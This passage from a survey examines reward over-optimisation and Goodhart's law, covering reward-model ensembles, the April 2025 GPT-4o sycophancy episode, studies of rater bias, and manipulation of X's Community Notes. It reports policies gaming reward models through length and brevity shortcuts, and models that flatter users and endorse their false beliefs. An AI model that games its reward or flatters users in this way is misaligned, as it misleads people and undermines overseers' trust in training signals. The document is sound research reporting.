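People had preferred Reddit summaries that were slightly longer and copied slightly more from the post. Training with the ensemble amplified these small preferences, doubling both the length of the summaries and the length of the longest passage copied from the post. In the news task, where the reward models judged only faithfulness, the summaries became very short and left out the numbers, so they made fewer specific claims that could be false.

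These failures fit the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. An ensemble's members tend to disagree about answers near the boundary between good and bad in the training data. Far from that data, they may all extend the same pattern, such as "slightly longer answers are better", and a variance penalty has no effect when the members agree.

Ensembles of either kind brought only small improvements on the news task. Eisenstein and colleagues think this is because every reward model gave high scores to the same simple shortcut, writing very short summaries, so combining five of them changed little.

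Two of these failures were in opposite directions. Models trained to judge the overall quality of a summary favoured long ones, and models trained to judge faithfulness favoured short ones. Combining the two scores might therefore have kept length in check, which adding five more models of either kind would not have done. This is a conjecture, because Eisenstein and colleagues did not test it and the two tasks used different texts. It is still a concrete example of how combining criteria could cancel errors that remain when combining models trained on the same criterion.

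### Audits of reward models from different families

In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab published audits of reward models from different developers. The audits estimate how strongly the models' errors are correlated, which affects Afrin and Shihab's search bounds. The models judge the general quality of answers, so this is again an ensemble of models.

In one audit, two small language models each wrote up to 32 answers to each of 200 test prompts. A panel of four reward models scored the answers. Two were from the DeBERTa family, one was based on Google's Gemma and one on a model from the French company Mistral. A fifth reward model, based on Meta's Llama, served as the proxy for the answers' true quality. The panel was equivalent to about 1.5 independent reward models, which implies an average correlation of about 0.55 between the four models' errors under the formula for the effective number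 of signals.

Afrin and Shihab compared the panel with one of its members in choosing the best of 32 answers:

| | First language model: one reward model | Four | Second language model: one reward model | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much the winner's score exaggerated its quality | 1.19 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| Quality lost by missing the best candidate | 1.80 | 1.62 | 1.72 | 1.45 |

The panel reduced the exaggeration by 33% and 46%, but the loss of quality by only 10% and 16%. A developer using the panel would therefore have judged the chosen answer's quality much more accurately, though the answer itself would not have been much better.

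The comparison covers only one panel of four, and the panel may have done better because of which models it added rather than how many. The estimate of 1.5 may also be too low, because random error in the Llama-based model makes the panel's errors seem more correlated than they are.

In a separate check, Afrin and Shihab scored the same answers with two reward models outside the ensemble, one based on Llama and one on Mistral. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the two models tended to rank answers in opposite orders. Scores this unreliable are a poor way to measure an ensemble's errors on open-ended prompts.

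Mathematics allows a better test because a program can check the answers. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems. They scored the answers with all 31 possible panels made from five reward models, and tested several rules for combining the scores. On the 120 problems they had set aside for the final test, the best of 32 answers was correct as follows:

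| Chosen by | Correct answers out of 120 |
|---|---|
| The best single reward model | 9 |
| Plain mean of five | 12 |
| Minimum of five | 13 |
| Mean minus a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights based on the measured error correlations | 13 |
| A perfect judge | 44 |

The more elaborate rules got one more problem right than the plain mean, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Using five reward models raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over the average single model, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. This supports using ensembles, but the five models still missed most of the correct answers available. The language model that wrote the answers solved only about 3% of the problems on a single attempt, and the results may differ for a more capable one.

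Afrin and Shihab also tried to use the measured errors to guarantee a limit on how far a winning score could be wrong. With 80 pairs of answers, the guarantee was too loose to rule anything out. They estimate that a useful one would need around 100,000 pairs. In a small pilot, they trained policies on the prompts where reward models disagreed most. Compared with training on random prompts, this raised an outside judge's score by an average of 0.023 across three training runs. The interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069, so the pilot does not show whether choosing prompts by disagreement helps.

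### Six kinds of feedback about one reward

An ensemble can also draw on different kinds of evidence. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on six:

- ratings of a piece of behaviour from 1 to 10
- comparisons between two pieces of behaviour
- demonstrations of good behaviour
- corrections, which replace a flawed attempt with a better one
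- descriptions, which assign a value to a type of situation and action
- comparisons between two such descriptions

They worked with simulated robots and cars rather than language models. In six of their ten environments a simulated body learns to move, in one a robot arm sweeps an object into a target, and the other three are driving tasks. The researchers used software instead of people to generate all six kinds of feedback from each environment's built-in reward. The demonstrations and corrections came from agents they had already trained to do well.

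Researchers trained a separate reward model on 10,000 examples of each kind of feedback, then trained new agents on each model's scores. In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the expert agents. In others, such as a simulated swimmer and a four-legged "ant", agents trained on the learned rewards did much worse than those trained on the built-in reward. Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally gave the best results, though demonstrations did best for the swimmer.

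Descriptions may have succeeded partly because the feedback was simulated. The software grouped similar situations and actions and reported each group's average built-in reward, which is more precise than anything a person is likely to say about "situations like these". When Metz and colleagues added random errors to the feedback, the resulting agents got worse by an amount that depended on the kind of feedback.

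They also combined the six reward models into an ensemble. These models differ from each other more than reward models that vary only in their random seed, because someone rating behaviour and someone demonstrating it could make quite different mistakes. But all six kinds of feedback come from the same built-in reward, so all six models estimate one reward. Even a large gain from combining them would not show that separate ratings of, say, accuracy and harmlessness weaken Goodhart's law.

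Simulation also leaves out the consistent biases that make human feedback difficult to combine. Metz and colleagues added random noise, but a person's bias may affect a rating, a comparison and a correction in the same way. For example, someone who mistakes speed for skill would rate fast driving highly, prefer it in comparisons and demonstrate it. Metz and colleagues recommend studies with human subjects to measure such errors.

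### Stopping each component before it does harm

In 2023, Ted Moskovitz and colleagues studied over-optimisation in a score that combined several different kinds of components. They found that each component had a point beyond which raising it made the results worse, and they used constraints to keep training from pushing any component past that point. Their study comes closer to testing an ensemble of criteria than any of the experiments with reward models that measure one quality.

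The constraint in Safe RLHF protects people from too much of something bad, while Moskovitz and colleagues limit something that is good only up to a point.

Suppose a developer rewards detail and politeness, and fresh human judgments show that answers improve until the detail score reaches 6, then get worse. A weighted sum would keep rewarding detail past 6. With a constraint at 6, the policy gains nothing from more detail and has to improve the answer in some other way. The constraint works like stopping training early, but it applies to one component at a time. Stopping the whole run when detail reached 6 might leave the answers less polite than they could be.

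The approach needs evidence from outside the combined score about where each point lies, because every component may still be rising when the answers start to get worse. The right limit for one component can also depend on the others. Readers might welcome a lot of detail in a well-organised answer but find it tiresome in a muddled one. If so, a limit that a developer found by varying detail alone would be wrong for a policy that also improves organisation.

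The finding is also evidence against the claim that combining different signals is enough on its own to prevent over-optimisation, because a developer still needs to stop each one. Similarly, when Yuan and colleagues trained a model on accuracy, format and length together, the combined score rose while accuracy fell.

### Several criteria against one overall rating

None of these experiments compared over-optimisation under several human-rated criteria with over-optimisation under one overall rating at the same labelling cost. That comparison would test the central claim directly. Coste, Eisenstein, Afrin, Shihab and their colleagues tested whether several models of one quality work better than a single model. Metz and colleagues varied the form of the feedback but not the underlying reward.

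Some studies of assistants come close to testing how separate ratings compare with one overall rating as optimisation increases. Ji and colleagues compared separate rankings of helpfulness and harmlessness with one overall ranking, but two rankings require more work from annotators than one, and the reported win rates describe only finished assistants. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tracked quality as optimisation increased, but they compared two ways of combining helpfulness and harmlessness and did not include an overall rating.

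A developer with a fixed labeling budget has to divide it among the criteria. The limit derived by Aouad and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much is lost by doing so. If $p$ is again 0.01, a reward model trained on 100,000 comparisons of one quality allows a gain of at most 3.90 standard deviations in that quality. With four qualities and 25,000 comparisons of each, the limit for each is 3.53, about 10% lower. If this carries over to real reward models, dividing the labels does little harm compared with leaving out three of four qualities that people care about. But an overall rating doesn't necessarily leave them out, because annotators can consider all four when they choose.

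A fair experiment would give two groups of similar annotators the same answers and the same number of paid hours. One group would give overall preferences, and the other would judge each criterion separately. The researchers would train reward models of the same size on both sets of labels and fix the aggregation rule in advance. They would then run best-of-K against each score with increasing K and ask new annotators to compare the selected answers. They would also need a third score, the mean of several models trained on the overall preferences, to distinguish the benefit of different criteria from the benefit of more reward models.

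The gold-model method could make this cheaper, but it would need one gold model for each criterion and a formula for the true overall value. The researchers would have to choose that formula, and their choice could decide the result. For example, defining true value as the sum of the gold scores would favour reward models trained on those same criteria. Using human judges at the end of the experiment avoids that problem, though the judges may share the biases of the people who supplied the labels.

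## When feedback loops and shared biases defeat the combination

Developers already train deployed systems on several signals, and some of the resulting failures have been documented. One of the most detailed accounts covers an April 2025 update to ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT with a weighted set of reward signals. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company chooses these signals by considering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing a GPT-4o update that added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

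The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company gave no weights and did not separate the effects of the changes, so the thumbs signal is a likely but unproven cause.

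A new signal can have this effect without making the old one any less accurate. Suppose a tactful correction scores 3 on the primary signal and 0 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 2 on both. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and the thumbs signal a weight of $w$, the correction totals 3 and the flattering answer totals $2 + 2w$. The flattering answer wins when $w$ exceeds 0.5, even though the correction still scores higher on the primary signal.

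OpenAI's tests on prepared questions generally looked good, and so did an A/B test with a small number of users. But the company judged its A/B tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, much the same evidence that the new reward was based on, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on them. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

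Early use had made the problem clear by Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give hands-on testing more weight, and let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results are good.

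### A bias that raters share

Asking users for several ratings instead of a thumbs-up would not necessarily have helped. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on advice about personal conflicts. In the first, 804 people read about a dispute in which members of a Reddit forum had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, then saw an AI answer that sided with either the narrator or the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an assistant over eight rounds.

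In both experiments, people who received the sycophantic answers rated their quality about 9% higher, trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again. But they were less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising, by 28% in the first experiment and 10% in the second. Averaging the three ratings would still have favoured the sycophantic assistant, because none of them measured this willingness.

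A later version of the study appeared in *Science* with 2,405 participants. It found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. Delivering the same content in a more neutral tone made no difference, as ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* reports. A signal that penalised gushing language would therefore miss the problem.

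Confident prose produces a similar bias. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models answer either cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors more often when an answer was assertive. Assertiveness also correlated with ratings of overall quality (0.68), although better answers may sound more assured.

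In another test, Hosking and colleagues showed annotators an answer to a different question from the one on the screen and told them to judge facts regardless of the question. The answer was irrelevant but no less factual, yet annotators still marked it down for factual errors, which looks like the halo effect.

Training can turn a slight shared preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider prompts in which the user believes something false. Let $p$ be the share of answers that agree with the user before training, and let $b$ be one divided by the weight of the KL penalty. If training reaches the best policy for reward $r$, the odds of an agreeing answer become

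$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{br} \mid \text{agrees}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{br} \mid \text{corrects}\right]}$$

where both averages are over answers from the untrained policy. Suppose 55% of raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction and the answers don't otherwise differ. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives agreeing answers a lead of 0.2. If 20% of answers agreed before training, 65% will agree afterwards with a KL penalty of 0.1, and 93% with a penalty of 0.05.

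Averaging scores does not remove a bias that every criterion shares. If three criteria each score answers that agree with the user 0.2 higher than answers that correct the user, the average favours agreement by 0.2. Adding a fourth score, from fact-checkers rating accuracy, brings that difference to zero if it favours corrections by 0.6. A new criterion therefore has to favour corrections strongly enough to offset the combined bias of the others.

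Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As K increased, best-of-K made agreement more common on these questions and rarer on the others, so optimisation can reduce sycophancy when corrections score higher.

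It is less certain how much of this bias comes from human raters. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of Anthropic's comparisons, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of human preference. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how much each answer validated the user, and found only a weak preference for the more validating answer. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the more validating answer was preferred, minus the percentage in which the less validating one was.

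| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Mistaken moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | Crowdworkers imagining that they had written the request | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. This weakens the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter. The bias can still do harm, since a lead of 0.2 can be enough, and Chatbot Arena's users favoured responses that validated mistaken moral claims.

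Well-meant criteria can also make a model sycophantic even when no humans rate its answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from an AI judge whose rubrics emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. This model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained with rubrics that played those values down. The researchers had chosen values likely to cause this, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

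Some sycophancy arises after training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. OpenAI had noticed that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. Tests that leave out personal information could miss this kind of sycophancy.

### Preferences that shift with exposure

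Stray argued that what analysts read can influence their ratings as well as their clicks. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* includes a simple model of such a loop. A recommender shows one item at a time, and a number $x_t$ describes the item shown in round $t$, which might run from 0 for calm to 1 for sensational. The user has an intrinsic preference $\theta$, but past items pull the preference they declare towards themselves:

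$$\theta_t = \frac{a\theta + \sum_{j=1}^{t} x_j}{a + t}$$

The intrinsic preference counts as much as $a$ items, so someone with a low $a$ is easily influenced. For example, a person with an intrinsic preference of 0.2 might see only items at 1. If $a$ is 5, their declared preference reaches 0.6 after five items and 0.92 after 45. If $a$ is 50, it reaches only 0.27 after five items and 0.58 after 45.

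After each item, the user says whether they would like a higher or lower number, and the recommender moves that way by $\omega/t$, where $\omega$ sets the size of its steps. Its score over 100 rounds is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} \frac{1}{0.00001 + (\theta_t - x_t)^2}$$

The designers have to choose $\omega$ before they release the recommender. They correctly estimate the intrinsic preference at 0.2, but they assume that $a$ is 50 when it is really 5. Although the estimated and true scores had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 randomly drawn values of $\omega$, the value with the highest estimated score (61,099) had a true score of only 986, while another value would have achieved a true score of 56,539.

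The scoring formula exaggerates the drop. An exact match adds 100,000 to the score, while a miss by 0.1 adds about 100, so a few near-perfect rounds can determine the total. The paper does not present the example as compelling evidence about real systems. Even the example's "true" score compares each item with the declared preference instead of the intrinsic one, so a recommender gets credit for satisfying a taste it created.

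Although the users in this model answer honestly, asking them more questions would not solve the problem if exposure to the feed shifted every answer. Someone who has grown used to sensational videos may rate a calm one lower on interest, time well spent and desire to return. To detect the shift, a platform could randomly assign similar people to one of two feeds for a few months, then ask both groups to rate the same videos. A difference in ratings would show that the feeds had changed people's judgments, but not which group's judgments the platform should follow.

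### Side effects of ranking by stated preference

Sincere preferences can also have consequences that people did not consider when they answered. Smitha Milli and colleagues examined this in an audit of Twitter, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected, for each person, the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

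The table shows how Twitter's ranking differed from the newest-first list, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' view of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

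People preferred the political tweets they would have seen by default to the ones Twitter selected. The researchers therefore built a third list from the same tweets, based only on whether each person said they wanted to see tweets like the one shown. "Yes" counted as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and each person's list contained their ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random.

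This list was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the opposing side. Hostility fell because the list included fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. A platform that ranked this way might make its users' feeds more pleasant but also more one-sided.

Milli and colleagues added a second criterion, breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side. This greatly reduced such hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. With only three possible answers, there must have been many ties, so the rule could change much of the list without overriding anyone's stated preference.

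These rankings were exploratory, and each drew on only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter's algorithm had chosen. A platform with thousands of tweets to choose from might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

### Raters who set out to mislead

On X, users can write Community Notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. The platform wants to publish notes that people with opposing views find helpful, so its algorithm models the rating of note $n$ by user $u$ as

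$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, $i_u$ is how generous the user is, and $i_n$ is how helpful the note is. The last term is positive when the user's bias $f_u$ and the note's bias $f_n$ have the same sign. X publishes a note, roughly, if its estimated helpfulness is above 0.4 and its estimated bias is between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.17 and users of average generosity ($i_u = 0$) have biases of 0.8 or −0.8. A partisan note with a helpfulness of 0.1 and a bias of 0.6 gets predicted ratings of 0.75 from one side and −0.21 from the other. A neutral note with a helpfulness of 0.5 gets 0.67 from both. X would publish only the neutral note, even though one side would rate the partisan note higher.

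Outsiders can't know what real raters intend, so *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested X's published code on simulated ratings. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm published all but 1.3% of the helpful ones. In a larger simulation, with 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes, each person rated a realistic share of the notes. The algorithm then missed at least about 40% of the helpful notes, even with honest raters. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those it published were unhelpful.

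A small minority of dishonest raters could do far more damage. In one set of simulations, they independently marked down any note that was helpful enough to publish. Once they made up about 12% of all raters, only unhelpful notes were published. X's filter excludes people whose ratings match the final decisions less than two-thirds of the time. It worked well while dishonest raters were fewer, but above 12% they influenced the decisions themselves, so the filter no longer excluded them.

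In other simulations, dishonest raters coordinated to suppress only the helpful notes with a particular political bias. When they made up about 20% of all raters, they blocked every helpful note they targeted and left other notes almost unaffected. The share needed to block 90% of the targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and which notes they chose to rate.

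Truong and colleagues made the attack somewhat easier than it would be in reality, because their dishonest raters acted on each note's true helpfulness. The results show what manipulation could achieve but aren't evidence that anyone has done it. Coordinated suppression would leave a visible trace, since it cut the share of targeted notes that were published from about 20% to 1%. But to see that drop, the platform would need a reliable way to tell which notes belonged to the targeted group, and the algorithm's own estimates of bias can be poor. The uncoordinated attack is harder to notice unless someone outside the system checks the quality of the published notes.

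### Safeguards and their costs

Comparing signals cannot reveal an error they all share. Developers can keep one human measure out of training and use it only to check the result, as OpenAI did informally with expert testers before the GPT-4o release. The measure should cover something the rewards might miss, such as whether an answer corrected a mistaken user. It also needs enough judgments to detect a problem. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 65% in the share of good answers, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 1,400 judgments of each version. Detecting a fall of one percentage point would require about 33,000.

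Those judgments also become less useful each time the developer uses them to choose between versions. Picking the best of 100 versions by held-out score is a form of best-of-K, and it favours versions whose scores are too high. A developer can set aside a second measure for the final decision, but has to pay for more judgments.

Raters who did not write the prompt may be less inclined to reward agreement with it. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that sycophancy is worse when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, because raters who hold a mistaken belief will favour answers that share it. The small preference for validation in Community Alignment may reflect its choice of raters and instructions, but its prompts and answers also differed from those in the other datasets. Outside raters also know less about what the user needed and may hold the same misconception.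 Experts can correct more factual errors, but they cost more and cannot say whether an answer suited a particular person.

Delayed judgments could capture consequences that nobody can see when an answer appears. In its first statement about GPT-4o, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A developer could ask a week later whether advice about a quarrel had helped, but fewer people would reply, much else would have happened in the meantime, and each new version would take longer to test. People may also still believe what the assistant told them. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic answers left people more convinced that they were in the right, so asking what they did next would be more informative than asking whether the advice was good.

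Developers can also limit how hard they optimise. In the example where raters slightly prefer agreement, raising the KL penalty from 0.1 to 1 would hold the share of agreeing answers to 23% instead of 65%. But the penalty limits improvements just as much, so a better kind of answer with the same lead in reward would also rise only from 20% to 23%. For recommenders and best-of-K, developers can limit how selective the system is, and this limit may have to be strict if errors are heavy-tailed.

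A narrower limit would penalise only agreement with false claims. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. In the same example it is 0.2, equal to the lead that agreeing answers had. To apply it, developers would need to know which claims are false and detect agreement reliably, even when an answer only implies it. A policy trained with this penalty could still learn to endorse false beliefs in ways the detector misses.
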